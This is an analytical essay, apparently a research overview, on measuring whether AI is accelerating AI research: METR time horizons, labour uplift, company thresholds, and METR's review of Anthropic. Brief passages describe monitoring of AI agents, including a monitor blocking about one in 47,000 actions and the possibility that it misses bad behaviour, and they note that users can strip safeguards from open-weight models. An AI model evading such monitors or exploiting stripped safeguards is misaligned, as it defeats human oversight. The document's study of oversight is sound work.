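Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the lag of the best open-weight models by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched their scores. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was 93 days behind. This was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which had been 64 days behind when its weights came out in November. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These figures grow by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. Epoch AI used a different measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and found an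 average lag of four months in the first part of 2026.

The lag is longer in cyber. In October 2026, Barry, writing for Epoch AI, estimated it at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. AISI had estimated four to seven months in July, down from six to ten in 2025. In December, AISI found in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that Moonshot's model did about as well as an Anthropic model from June on three new cyber ranges, although neither completed AISI's hardest range.

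At today's pace, lags this short make a lasting monopoly unlikely. But if progress accelerated and the lags stayed the same, the gap in capability would grow. If progress were ten times as fast, open models would be behind by what now takes about 30 months of progress overall, and 60 to 70 months in cyber. If it were only 1.5 times as fast, the overall gap would be four and a half months of progress at today's pace.

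The lags might change. Raschka compares only models that the public can use, and companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones. During an acceleration, a company might stop releasing its best models and use them only for its own research. Followers would then have no product to study, and the lag would probably grow. However, other closed developers are closer competitors to the leader than open-weight models are. One may be only weeks behind, and its staff may know much of what the leader's staff know.

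The spread of capability makes it harder for one state to dominate the others, but it also gives dangerous tools to many more people. AISI points out that users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model and that its developer can never recall it.

### Important capability without an explosion

The Zero Energy results are strategically important despite their limits, because a state or criminal group that can search a well-protected network for a few hundred dollars has options that used to require a team of rare experts.

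This capability emerged without an intelligence explosion. In July 2026, a few months before the tests, Cunningham and colleagues concluded that the feedback loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself. AI probably helped to build the Astra models, and cyber capability has improved faster than expected. Between November 2025 and February 2026, AISI's estimate of the doubling time for cyber tasks fell from eight months to 4.7 months, and newer models have since beaten that trend. But staff, chips and spending were also growing quickly while these gains were made.

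Capability of this kind will also spread without an explosion. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026. If open models remain six to seven months behind in cyber skills, people will be able to download a model with similar skills in about spring 2027. That date is only a rough guide, because AISI warned in July that past lags do not show whether open models will repeat the latest jumps.

A decisive advantage requires much more, and a long lead may not provide it. The United States tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union did not test one until August 1949. The United States did not use its four-year monopoly to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb. It had few bombs at first, could not be sure of winning quickly and was unwilling to start another war. A state with an AI lead worth 30 months of progress might have only three months to act, and it would face rivals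 that already have nuclear weapons. To gain a decisive advantage, it would need a way to stop them from retaliating, and this would have to work the first time, without a realistic test.

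## Indicators and company thresholds

If an acceleration can make a three-month lead equal to 30 months of progress, rivals and governments need to notice it soon after it starts. The sign would be a rise in the rate of improvement that growth in chips and staff cannot explain. Tests of finished models measure that rate most directly, but their results come months after the research behind them. Data on how researchers work are more current, but it is harder to estimate progress from them.

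### Time horizons and capability scores

METR bases its time horizons on a set of mostly software tasks and normally reports them at a 50% success rate. It originally found that horizons doubled every seven months. After it added longer tasks in January 2026, the estimated doubling time for models released since 2024 was three to four months. The essay *METR Time Horizons* converts this to roughly tenfold growth a year, up from 3.3-fold. Extrapolating a three-month doubling time, Chan and colleagues tentatively expect that by mid-2028 AI will complete research projects that take people several months.

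The trend is steady as long as the doubling time stays constant, however short it is. In 2024, when AI contributed little to research, the doubling time fell below seven months. *METR Time Horizons* links this drop to reinforcement learning, which companies could expand quickly from a small base, and predicts slower growth once this training uses a large share of their compute. A new training method can therefore shorten the doubling time without any feedback loop.

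The choice of success rate also affects the measured time horizon and how fast it grows. For OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, from November 2025, METR estimated a horizon of just under four hours at a 50% success rate and 41 minutes at 80%. For Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, the figures were 12 hours and 70 minutes. The 50% horizon tripled in three months, while the 80% horizon grew 1.7-fold. A 50% success rate may be good enough for experiments that are easy to check and repeat, but not for decisions about a three-month training run.

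METR is also running out of tasks hard enough to test the best models. Most of the tasks used for its original estimates took people eight hours or less, and METR acknowledges in its *Progress Report* (2026) that even the expanded set is nearly saturated. When the best models fail only a few tasks, a few results can change the estimate substantially.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is less vulnerable to saturation because it combines many benchmarks. The relevant figure is its slope, the number of points leading models gain in a year, which roughly doubled in early 2024, around the time of the change in time horizons. Anthropic keeps an internal version of the index, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company now improves its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. OpenAI included its own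 version in a November report, *Research acceleration* (2026), which has the same title as its September report.

A slope can mislead if the earlier period was unusual, since a return to normal after a slow year looks like an acceleration. The slope also reflects both training compute and software. A company that suddenly bought many more chips would see its scores rise faster even if AI had done none of its research.

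### Algorithmic efficiency

Efficiency is closer to the loop itself, and in Tadepalli's model it is the most valuable quantity to know precisely.

Existing estimates of progress in training efficiency differ too much to reveal an acceleration when combined. Chan and colleagues use a doubling time of 4.5 months, or about 6.3-fold a year, while the training needed to match GPT-2 has fallen about 2.5-fold a year. Progress twice as fast as 2.5-fold a year would be 6.25-fold a year, so using the lower estimate for the past and the higher one for the present would show a doubling in speed that came entirely from the change of method.

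A company could avoid this by training models to the same score every few months, using its latest methods each time. It would need to do this at more than one scale, because some improvements help large models much more than small ones.

### Labour uplift and the trouble with asking

Labour uplift is how many times faster researchers would have to work without AI to match what they do with it. The easiest way to estimate it is to ask researchers, but METR's 2025 trial showed that such estimates can be badly wrong. Experienced open-source developers worked on real tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The developers believed AI had made them faster, but it had slowed them down.

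That result describes the AI tools of early 2025, so it no longer shows what AI can do. It is still important evidence about self-reports, because the developers were wrong even about the direction of the effect.

METR's 2026 follow-up suggests that newer models speed developers up, but it could not reliably measure by how much. According to METR, some developers declined to take part, or withheld certain tasks, because they expected AI to speed up that work. The trial therefore missed many of the cases in which AI helps most, and the true gain was probably larger than measured. Many developers had also begun to run several agents at once. Someone who supervises four agents for four hours may finish four tasks that each took four hours, so time per task no longer measures their output.

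Self-reported speed-ups at Anthropic have risen steeply, but the figures do not form a trend because the three groups surveyed answered different questions. *wunan's shortform* quotes a median uplift of two and a mean above three among heavy users in early 2026. Engineers surveyed later about Claude Mythos Preview reported a fourfold gain. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that by October, staff who answered informal Slack polls with emoji put their average speed-up from the best internal model at about 12-fold. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence.

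A 12-fold uplift would not make AI progress 12 times as fast. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out how much uplift it would take to double the pace of overall progress:

1. Chips supply part of the progress and do not speed up, so software progress must become two to three times as fast.
2. If labour and experiment compute have equal weight, research effort grows with the square root of labour. Labour must therefore rise by the square of two to three, or about 4- to 9-fold.
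3. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner. To maintain the new pace, the uplift must keep growing, and after several months it might need to be about 10-fold.

The result is close to what the staff report, but this agreement depends on the weight given to experiment compute. If that weight is two-thirds, as in Ho and Whitfill's estimates, labour must instead rise 8-fold to double the pace and 27-fold to triple it, and by more if ideas get harder to find. A doubled pace is therefore compatible with very different levels of uplift.

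### How much of the work AI leads

Anthropic publishes a more detailed measure in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It rates research tasks on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (fully autonomous work). At AL4, AI does most of a task from high-level instructions while a person supervises. Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and about 26% in August. It was at least a collaborator on more than 90% of the work, but did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

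*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, a Chinese technology site, 2026) explains how Anthropic produced these figures. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into its 378 kinds of task. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level.

A model that overrates Claude's independence would inflate the result. The boundaries between levels might also inflate it, because if many tasks were just short of "AI leads" in February, a modest improvement could have moved them all into that level. The share is also a poor measure of speed. If 26% is a share of working time, and Claude made that work instantaneous while the other 74% took as long as before, research would become only 1.35 times as fast. The actual effect could be larger, because Claude also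 helps with most of the remaining work.

AI's share of code is a cruder measure. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of the code Anthropic approved rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. In August the company said that Claude writes a "large majority" of merged code, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). This indicator has little room left to rise, and it counts code for a routine test the same as code for a new training method. It also doesn't measure who makes the important decisions, since an engineer may still make all of them while AI writes every line.

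OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

The intern's abilities are uneven. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that in November OpenAI's agents completed without help 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They passed 79% of tests on checking training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of trained models. A company needs efficient inference software to run millions of AI researchers, so this weakness could slow the loop if it persists.

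### Spending on agents

In early summer 2026, the heaviest tenth of agent users among OpenAI's researchers each used about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day. By the end of August they each used more than $7,000 worth a day, according to Patel, who cites OpenAI's September report. That would come to $1.75 million per researcher over 250 working days. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, written for Epoch AI, finds a similar growth rate across the company's researchers. In November, Udinmwen reported use of up to $23,000 a day.

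These are the prices customers pay for the same use, so OpenAI's own costs may be much lower. The heaviest users are also unrepresentative. Some may run agents on work they would not otherwise have considered worth doing, and failed runs cost as much as successful ones.

OpenAI also measures how long its agents run. In September, they ran for the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by a person in its research organisation. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) warns against reading this as a threefold speed-up, because the figure counts running time, not successful experiments or improved models. OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than its measures of agent use because research has many other bottlenecks.

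### Telling acceleration from a steady trend

Most of these indicators will rise whether or not the loop is gaining strength. The table sets out what would separate the two cases.

| Indicator | Steady trend | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Doubles at regular intervals | Doubling time keeps shrinking, at both 50% and 80% success |
| ECI slope | Same number of points gained each year | Yearly gain grows over several models while training compute grows no faster |
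| Algorithmic efficiency | Compute needed falls by the same factor each year | The yearly factor grows, with the method of measurement unchanged |
| Labour uplift | Settles at a higher level, which speeds up progress only temporarily | Keeps growing fast enough to make up for harder ideas |
| AI-led research | AI's share rises, but a fixed core of human tasks remains | The share left to people halves at shorter and shorter intervals |
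| Agent spending | Use grows without faster gains in efficiency | AI takes a growing share of the research budget, and efficiency gains speed up too |

The row on AI-led research uses the share of work left to people because that share limits the speed of research. Moving from 90% to 95% AI-led work halves the work left to people, as does moving from 50% to 75%.

No single row is enough. Efficiency could improve faster because a company had doubled its staff, for example.

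### The companies' thresholds

AI companies have written some of these indicators into their safety policies. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, whose current version Anthropic put into force on 8 July 2026, has two tests for automated research. A model passes the first if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second concerns the pace of progress across models, and Zinner (2026) sets out its conditions in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*:

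- Anthropic observes or expects two years' worth of baseline progress in one year.
- The baseline takes into account both the pace it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help.
- It is plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.
- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely.

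The policy distinguishes this from doubling researchers' productivity, which would speed up overall progress by much less.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have tests of both kinds. The table uses the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

| Company | What AI could replace | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All its research scientists and engineers, at competitive cost | Twice the baseline |
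| OpenAI ("Critical" level) | A research scientist, at a superhuman level | Five times the 2024 pace, sustained for several months |
| Google DeepMind | Any Google team working to improve AI, at comparable cost | Substantially faster than historical rates |

OpenAI also has a lower level, "High", for a model as useful as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. The differences in pace matter strategically because a rival three months behind would be six months of progress behind at Anthropic's threshold and 15 months behind at OpenAI's. Google DeepMind's wording leaves the company more room to decide what counts as "substantially". FutureSearch, which makes forecasts about AI, notes that the documentation for Gemini 4 Argon lists both of Google DeepMind's levels as not reached. It estimates about a 31% chance that the company will report reaching one before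 the end of 2027.

Zinner uses the documents for Anthropic's planned share sale to trace how the company's position changed within weeks. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had already occurred, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for pace. On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models.

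One day earlier, the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 had stated, with some uncertainty, that this model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the later one covers models that do not exist yet. It makes sense to allow a decision based on expectations when benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them. But outsiders cannot check this decision, because Anthropic has not disclosed which models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when.

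Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. Zinner describes plans to record all critical AI development, use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems, and test its models' alignment more systematically. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic does not commit to following them alone.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's judgement

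Anthropic applies its thresholds in periodic risk reports, and METR has reviewed two of them. In the first, from February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model causing a catastrophe by automating research. In May, METR agreed with that conclusion but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. That evidence was mainly a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

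METR criticised the survey's small sample, wording and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no", which matters when one person is 6% of the sample. More fundamentally, METR objected that the report overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before AI can do all of the research. METR accepted the report's conclusion mainly because its own tests had found that the model could not do research in key fields, and because nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated one of them.

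In August, Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) notes that the company was less confident and that its best task-based tests had saturated. Anthropic also updated the threshold for automated research in its *Risk Report* (2026), so the August rating is not directly comparable with February's. The public version of the report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two.

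METR saw the private version. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. It suggested that "roughly two" would have informed the public better than "less than two", which a reader of the public report could reasonably have taken to mean a factor of 1.3.

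METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its assessment, concluded in November, from evidence up to October, that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. These judgements concern different dates, so they need not conflict.

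The dispute over whether progress sped up by a factor of 1.97 or 2 matters little in practice, because the uncertainty is much larger than the difference. A threshold is more useful for setting a date by which safeguards must be ready than as an event to detect, because a company that waits until it is sure that progress has doubled will have spent months at the faster pace.

### What companies should report to governments

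Anthropic and OpenAI publish their indicators voluntarily and choose which ones to include. Chan and colleagues point out that existing reporting laws either don't adequately cover AI that companies use for their own research or don't specify which indicators to report. They want governments to consider requiring standard reports on three subjects.

Indicators can cover three topics. The first is the likelihood of an intelligence explosion, which depends on the returns to research effort and on how far research is held back by limited compute and data, slow processes, and tasks that resist automation. The second is whether an intelligence explosion has begun, which requires data on AI's share of research contributions and the pace of efficiency gains. The third is oversight, including how companies decide to expand internal use of AI, where AI influences important research decisions, and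 what incidents occur.

Anthropic's measurements show both the value and the limits of voluntary reports on oversight. IT之家 reports that the company analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August and found that its monitoring system had blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and people review about 50 of them. A low rate of blocked actions could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses bad behaviour, and an outsider would need to test the monitor to find out which.

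Chan and colleagues therefore propose oversight in addition to reports. Independent experts could evaluate AI systems before a company uses them internally, or work inside the company as auditors or supervisors, much as American nuclear regulators station inspectors at power plants. The strictest rules would apply to companies with the most advanced research systems.

Chan and colleagues want to know how companies divide their research spending between people, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. These figures would be especially informative because the share spent on running AI researchers shows how much an efficient company gains from extra AI labour. Doubling the number of AI researchers raises research effort by about 7% when that share is 10%, and by about 32% when it is 40%.

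Changes in the split over time could also help to settle whether experiment compute will hold the loop back. In the production function with a constant elasticity of substitution σ, spending on labour relative to experiment compute changes in proportion to:

(labour / experiment compute)^((σ−1)/σ)

Suppose AI makes research labour ten times as plentiful relative to experiment compute. If σ is 0.7, spending on labour relative to compute falls by almost two-thirds, because extra researchers are worth little without extra experiments. If σ is 2, that relative spending roughly triples. A few years of spending data, along with the amounts of labour and compute purchased, could therefore show whether compute will stall the loop or barely slow it.

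The split is most useful together with data on which tasks AI can do. Public figures cover only parts of it. Anthropic has reported how it divided its compute by purpose, between AI development and safety research, in one week of July. OpenAI's November report compares agent use with the cost of human labour but omits experiment compute, which Chan and colleagues also want in the comparison.

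## What has been measured inside AI companies

In August 2026 Anthropic gave METR access to its private figures so that an outside group could judge whether its models were improving faster and how much AI had contributed. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to about 2.5 full-time employees worked inside the company from 12 August to 29 October and conducted about fifteen interviews with its staff. METR published its assessment on 5 November.

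*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's description of the data it reviewed from Anthropic: benchmark scores for unreleased models, measurements from the main stages of training, the compute used for each kind of training, Anthropic's analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts for a future model. METR also reviewed staff numbers and AI use. According to Brinsa, Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. Midway through the review, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion.

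METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can examine only part of the support for either estimate.

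### How METR fitted the growth rate

The public part of the case rests on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR plotted models' scores against time and compared two slopes:

acceleration = slope since October 2025 / slope from March 2024 to October 2025

*dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong, redraws METR's graph with several other trend lines and gives the recent slope as about 29 points a year. A 1.9-fold acceleration then implies an earlier slope of about 15 points a year.

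| METR's analysis | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Range across alternative analysis choices | 1.1–2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

The 95% interval rules out a constant pace, but the lowest of the alternative analyses finds almost no acceleration. The choice of method therefore adds uncertainty that the interval doesn't include, nearly all of it toward lower estimates.

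METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later acceleration. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case its own scores could be the better guide to real progress. The public data are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

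METR's estimate also depends on the choice of baseline. Epoch AI found that growth in the best public scores sped up by 90% in April 2024, so March 2024 was not the start of a slow period for the industry as a whole. Anthropic could still have lagged behind that trend, and METR lists an unusually slow historical rate among the reasons its estimate might be too high.

### Why unreleased models change the picture

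METR dated each unreleased model by the day it became available to most Anthropic employees, which puts it on the same timeline as the public models. These extra points matter because the public scores fit two explanations. Progress may have sped up, or Claude Mythos Preview may have been a single large step up, perhaps because it was a bigger model, with progress before and after it continuing at the old rate. Naam argued in September that no acceleration was visible, and the public scores alone don't rule that out.

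A one-time jump in scores can look like a faster trend. Suppose scores rise by 15 points a year, with one extra jump of 8 points halfway through a year. A straight line that starts at the end of the old trend line and is fitted to evenly spaced scores from that year has a slope of about 24 points a year, 1.6 times the true rate. If growth has returned to 15 points a year, later models will score below this line, revealing that the trend was overestimated.

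Anthropic's later internal models did not fall back in this way. Mowshowitz reports that their results raised the estimated acceleration to about 1.9, from about 1.7 in the documentation for an earlier Claude Haiku model. He argues that these results rule out a step with no change in pace.

They do not rule out a step combined with a smaller acceleration. When dprkay allowed for a jump at Mythos, the later slope was still 1.63 times the earlier one. When dprkay let the slope change only ten weeks after an early version of Mythos became available, to give researchers time to use it, the ratio was 1.69. These are informal fits to a handful of points, some of which may not be independent. Two of the unreleased models share dates with public ones, and dprkay takes them to be versions of the same underlying models. Still, the fits suggest that allowing for a jump, the most obvious alternative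 explanation, lowers the estimated acceleration somewhat but does not eliminate it.

The pace may also have changed gradually. Epoch AI tests for acceleration by fitting curves that steepen continuously as well as straight lines with a break. dprkay suspects that Anthropic's progress was about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and reached twice the old rate only recently. If so, an average over the whole year would understate the current pace.

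### From faster progress to faster researchers

Cotra starts from METR's result to calculate that doubling the pace of progress needs a labour uplift of about 10. The first step is to work out how much faster software progress must be, which depends on how much of past progress came from chips, whose contribution has not sped up. For total progress to double, software progress must be three times as fast if chips supplied half of past progress, or 2.5 times as fast if they supplied a third. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it.

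The next step goes from software progress to research labour. Cotra assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and experiment compute, which gives:

research effort = labour^w × experiment compute^(1−w)

Here w is the weight of labour. If experiment compute grows no faster than before, the labour uplift needed at the start is the software speed-up raised to the power 1/w. With equal weights, this gives Cotra's range of 4 to 9. The last column below is calculated in reverse, starting from the average speed-up of about 12 that Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls.

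| Weight of labour | Uplift needed to double software progress | Uplift needed to triple it | Software speed-up from a 12-fold uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 8 | 27 | 2.3 |
| 1/2 | 4 | 9 | 3.5 |
| 2/3 | 2.8 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

If chips supplied half of past progress, a 12-fold uplift would make overall progress 1.6 times as fast in the first row, 2.2 times in the second and 3.1 times in the third. The first two figures are close to METR's estimate. The third is at the edge of what METR considers plausible, so if labour has two-thirds of the weight, the staff are probably overestimating their speed-up. Scarce compute would weaken the effect further. With equal weights and the elasticity of 0.7 that Epoch AI took from American manufacturing, a 12-fold uplift would make software progress only 2.5 times as fast.

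These figures all describe the start of an acceleration. Cotra's figure of 10 also allows for several months in which the easier ideas run out faster.

We can check that adjustment with the law of motion. Suppose software efficiency normally triples in a year and r is 1, so keeping the same pace takes twice the research effort each time efficiency doubles. If software progress runs at twice its usual pace, efficiency after six months is 1.7 times what it would otherwise have been. Holding that pace then takes about 3.5 times the usual effort (2 × 1.7), which, with equal weights, requires a labour uplift of 12. After a full year, efficiency is three times what it would otherwise have been, effort must be six times the usual level, and the uplift must reach 36.

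The staff's figure is therefore consistent with about six months of doubled software progress. It is consistent with a full year only if r is about 2, or if something other than AI caused much of the early acceleration. It is not consistent with the upper end of Cotra's range, three times the usual pace, which would require an uplift of 81 within six months. Cotra calls the estimate of 10 very uncertain and says the true figure could be substantially higher or lower.

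Cotra compares an uplift of 10 to putting researchers in a bubble where ten days pass for every day outside, so that they think, read and talk ten times as fast. Hiring nine more people for every researcher would achieve much less, because they would have to coordinate and would duplicate some of each other's work.

### How far to trust the staff's own figures

The agreement between Cotra's 10 and the staff's 12 would be stronger evidence if self-reports were reliable. In its review of Anthropic's February survey, METR cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions.

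Respondents to the Anthropic polls may also have reported how much faster they worked rather than how much more value they produced. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but said the value of their work had risen only by a factor of 1.4 to 2. Time saved on a task adds little value if the task wasn't worth much. If the Anthropic polls measured speed and the same ratio applied, the figure of 12 would fall to between 6 and 8. That would be enough to double software progress at first, but too little to sustain that pace for six months if r is 1.

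Anthropic's engineers had previously reported a much smaller gain in productivity, of fourfold. Earlier in 2026, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called a true fourfold labour uplift very unlikely. Either the uplift has since grown very quickly or the staff's answers exaggerate it.

Records of work avoid some of these problems. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, put this figure into several standard economic models, and all of them implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. Kwa had to assume that a line of code is as valuable as it was before 2025 and that code has not become wordier. That assumption is doubtful because agents can produce long programs with little effort. Others at METR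 disagree with Kwa's conclusion. The result is compatible with a much larger uplift by October, since it covers an earlier period and only the effect of coding agents.

### What the benchmark scores represent

METR limits its main conclusion to well-specified tasks and calls the link to broader, real-world capability uncertain. Salvaggio doubts that training on checkable answers improves judgement, and objects that benchmarks consist largely of problems with checkable answers. Faster gains on benchmarks therefore don't necessarily mean that models are getting better at research.

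That is a good reason not to treat AECI as a measure of how well AI does research, but METR mainly uses it to measure what Anthropic's research produces, whoever does it. If people and AI together now produce in one year the improvement that used to take two, research has become more productive at raising models' scores, even if the models have poor judgement. METR reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life".

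The objection still matters for future progress. If checkable skills are improving twice as fast but judgement is not, this is the narrow acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues describe, and it could stall once judgement limits research. Salvaggio adds that agents built from the same model tend to converge on similar ideas, so running more of them may not supply the variety that research needs. METR's tests of public models cannot easily settle this question. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure.

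Anthropic might also be tuning its models to the benchmarks, which would raise scores without making the models more useful. This would produce an apparent acceleration only if the tuning had increased, because a constant amount would inflate the slopes before and after October 2025 alike. An increase is possible, since a company that trains on more checkable problems will find some that resemble the tests. METR also notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. This could make the estimated acceleration too low, because a model that already passes nearly every task has little room to show further gains.

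The best test would be to run old and new models at the same time on new tasks that no developer had seen. If the newer models lost most of their lead, tuning would explain much of the acceleration.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

The 80% figure is a guess, and METR calls it substantially uncertain. METR is more confident in ruling out faster growth in training compute as the source of the acceleration. It also thinks factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, so the 80% describes the current pace and may not hold for the whole year.

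Hiring is one possible explanation. By dprkay's count, METR's published report quotes 11 researchers, of whom one named hiring as the biggest factor and another named it as one of the two biggest. Anthropic replaced a third researcher's favoured explanation with the words "redacted non-AI factor", so outsiders cannot judge how large that factor might be.

A better model can help only with research that begins after staff have learned to use it, and the results appear in a new model months later. dprkay guesses that improvements to the first stage of training take three to six months to show up. Claude Mythos Preview therefore cannot have caused an acceleration that began in October 2025. If AI caused it, earlier and weaker models must have been responsible, which makes METR's caution about late 2025 reasonable.

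Cotra's inference is sensitive to the share of the acceleration that came from AI. If AI supplied 80% of an acceleration from 1 to 1.9, it raised the pace by 0.72 to 1.72, close to the 1.7-fold figure that the AI Futures Project derived. With half of past progress coming from chips, AI would then have made software progress about 2.4 times as fast, and the initial labour uplift would be about 6. If AI supplied only half of the acceleration, it would have made software progress 1.9 times as fast, and an uplift of 3.6 would be enough.

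According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. These expectations make it slightly less likely that METR simply found what it was looking for, but they do not help establish whether AI caused the acceleration.

### The redactions

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information without METR's agreement. It said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It could not discuss key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, or details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

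These are close to the quantities that the models of the loop need most. An estimate of algorithmic progress over time would directly inform estimates of r, and details of bottlenecks would help show whether scarce compute or slow human tasks will hold research back. Anthropic's reason for withholding them is plausible, since a rival could learn from them which methods work, but the same reason applies to nearly everything that would let outsiders test the conclusion.

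Mowshowitz infers that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. METR does not go that far. The redacted evidence persuaded most of the METR staff involved that progress had roughly doubled, but METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to put it together.

Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain the full report and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal to subpoena Anthropic. A second evaluator with the same access as METR could also repeat the analysis without publishing the company's secrets. If two teams with different methods and industry ties reached similar figures, the public would have less need to rely on METR's judgement alone.

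### Whether METR is independent

Salvaggio says that Anthropic commissioned the assessment and that METR has close ties to the industry it monitors. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, and a finding that its technology was improving twice as fast could appeal to investors.

METR took no money from Anthropic for the assessment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens for its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, says that Anthropic invited METR in, and that METR relies on donations and accepts no compensation for its work. Several AI companies have given METR access and tokens, which it also uses for its own research and engineering. The tokens are valuable, but METR could probably do without them, because its *Updates* record about $71 million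 in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026.

*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic, under a different arrangement, pays the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic, while acknowledging that pooled or government funding would be better.

Money is only part of the dispute. In September, before the assessment came out, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has no powers that Anthropic cannot take away. Gyges relies partly on METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. The rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify people with such ties. During the assessment, one member of METR's team was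 in talks with Anthropic about a job and received an offer, which they declined. A colleague without the same conflict reviewed that person's work.

The assessment supports much of what Gyges said about powers and staffing. Two and a half full-time people had to make sense of an entire AI company's research, and Anthropic could cancel the check of its compute and decide what the public would read. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic required that evaluators hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial requirement more clearly than the operational one, because it cannot do this kind of work without Anthropic's permission. METR acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions.

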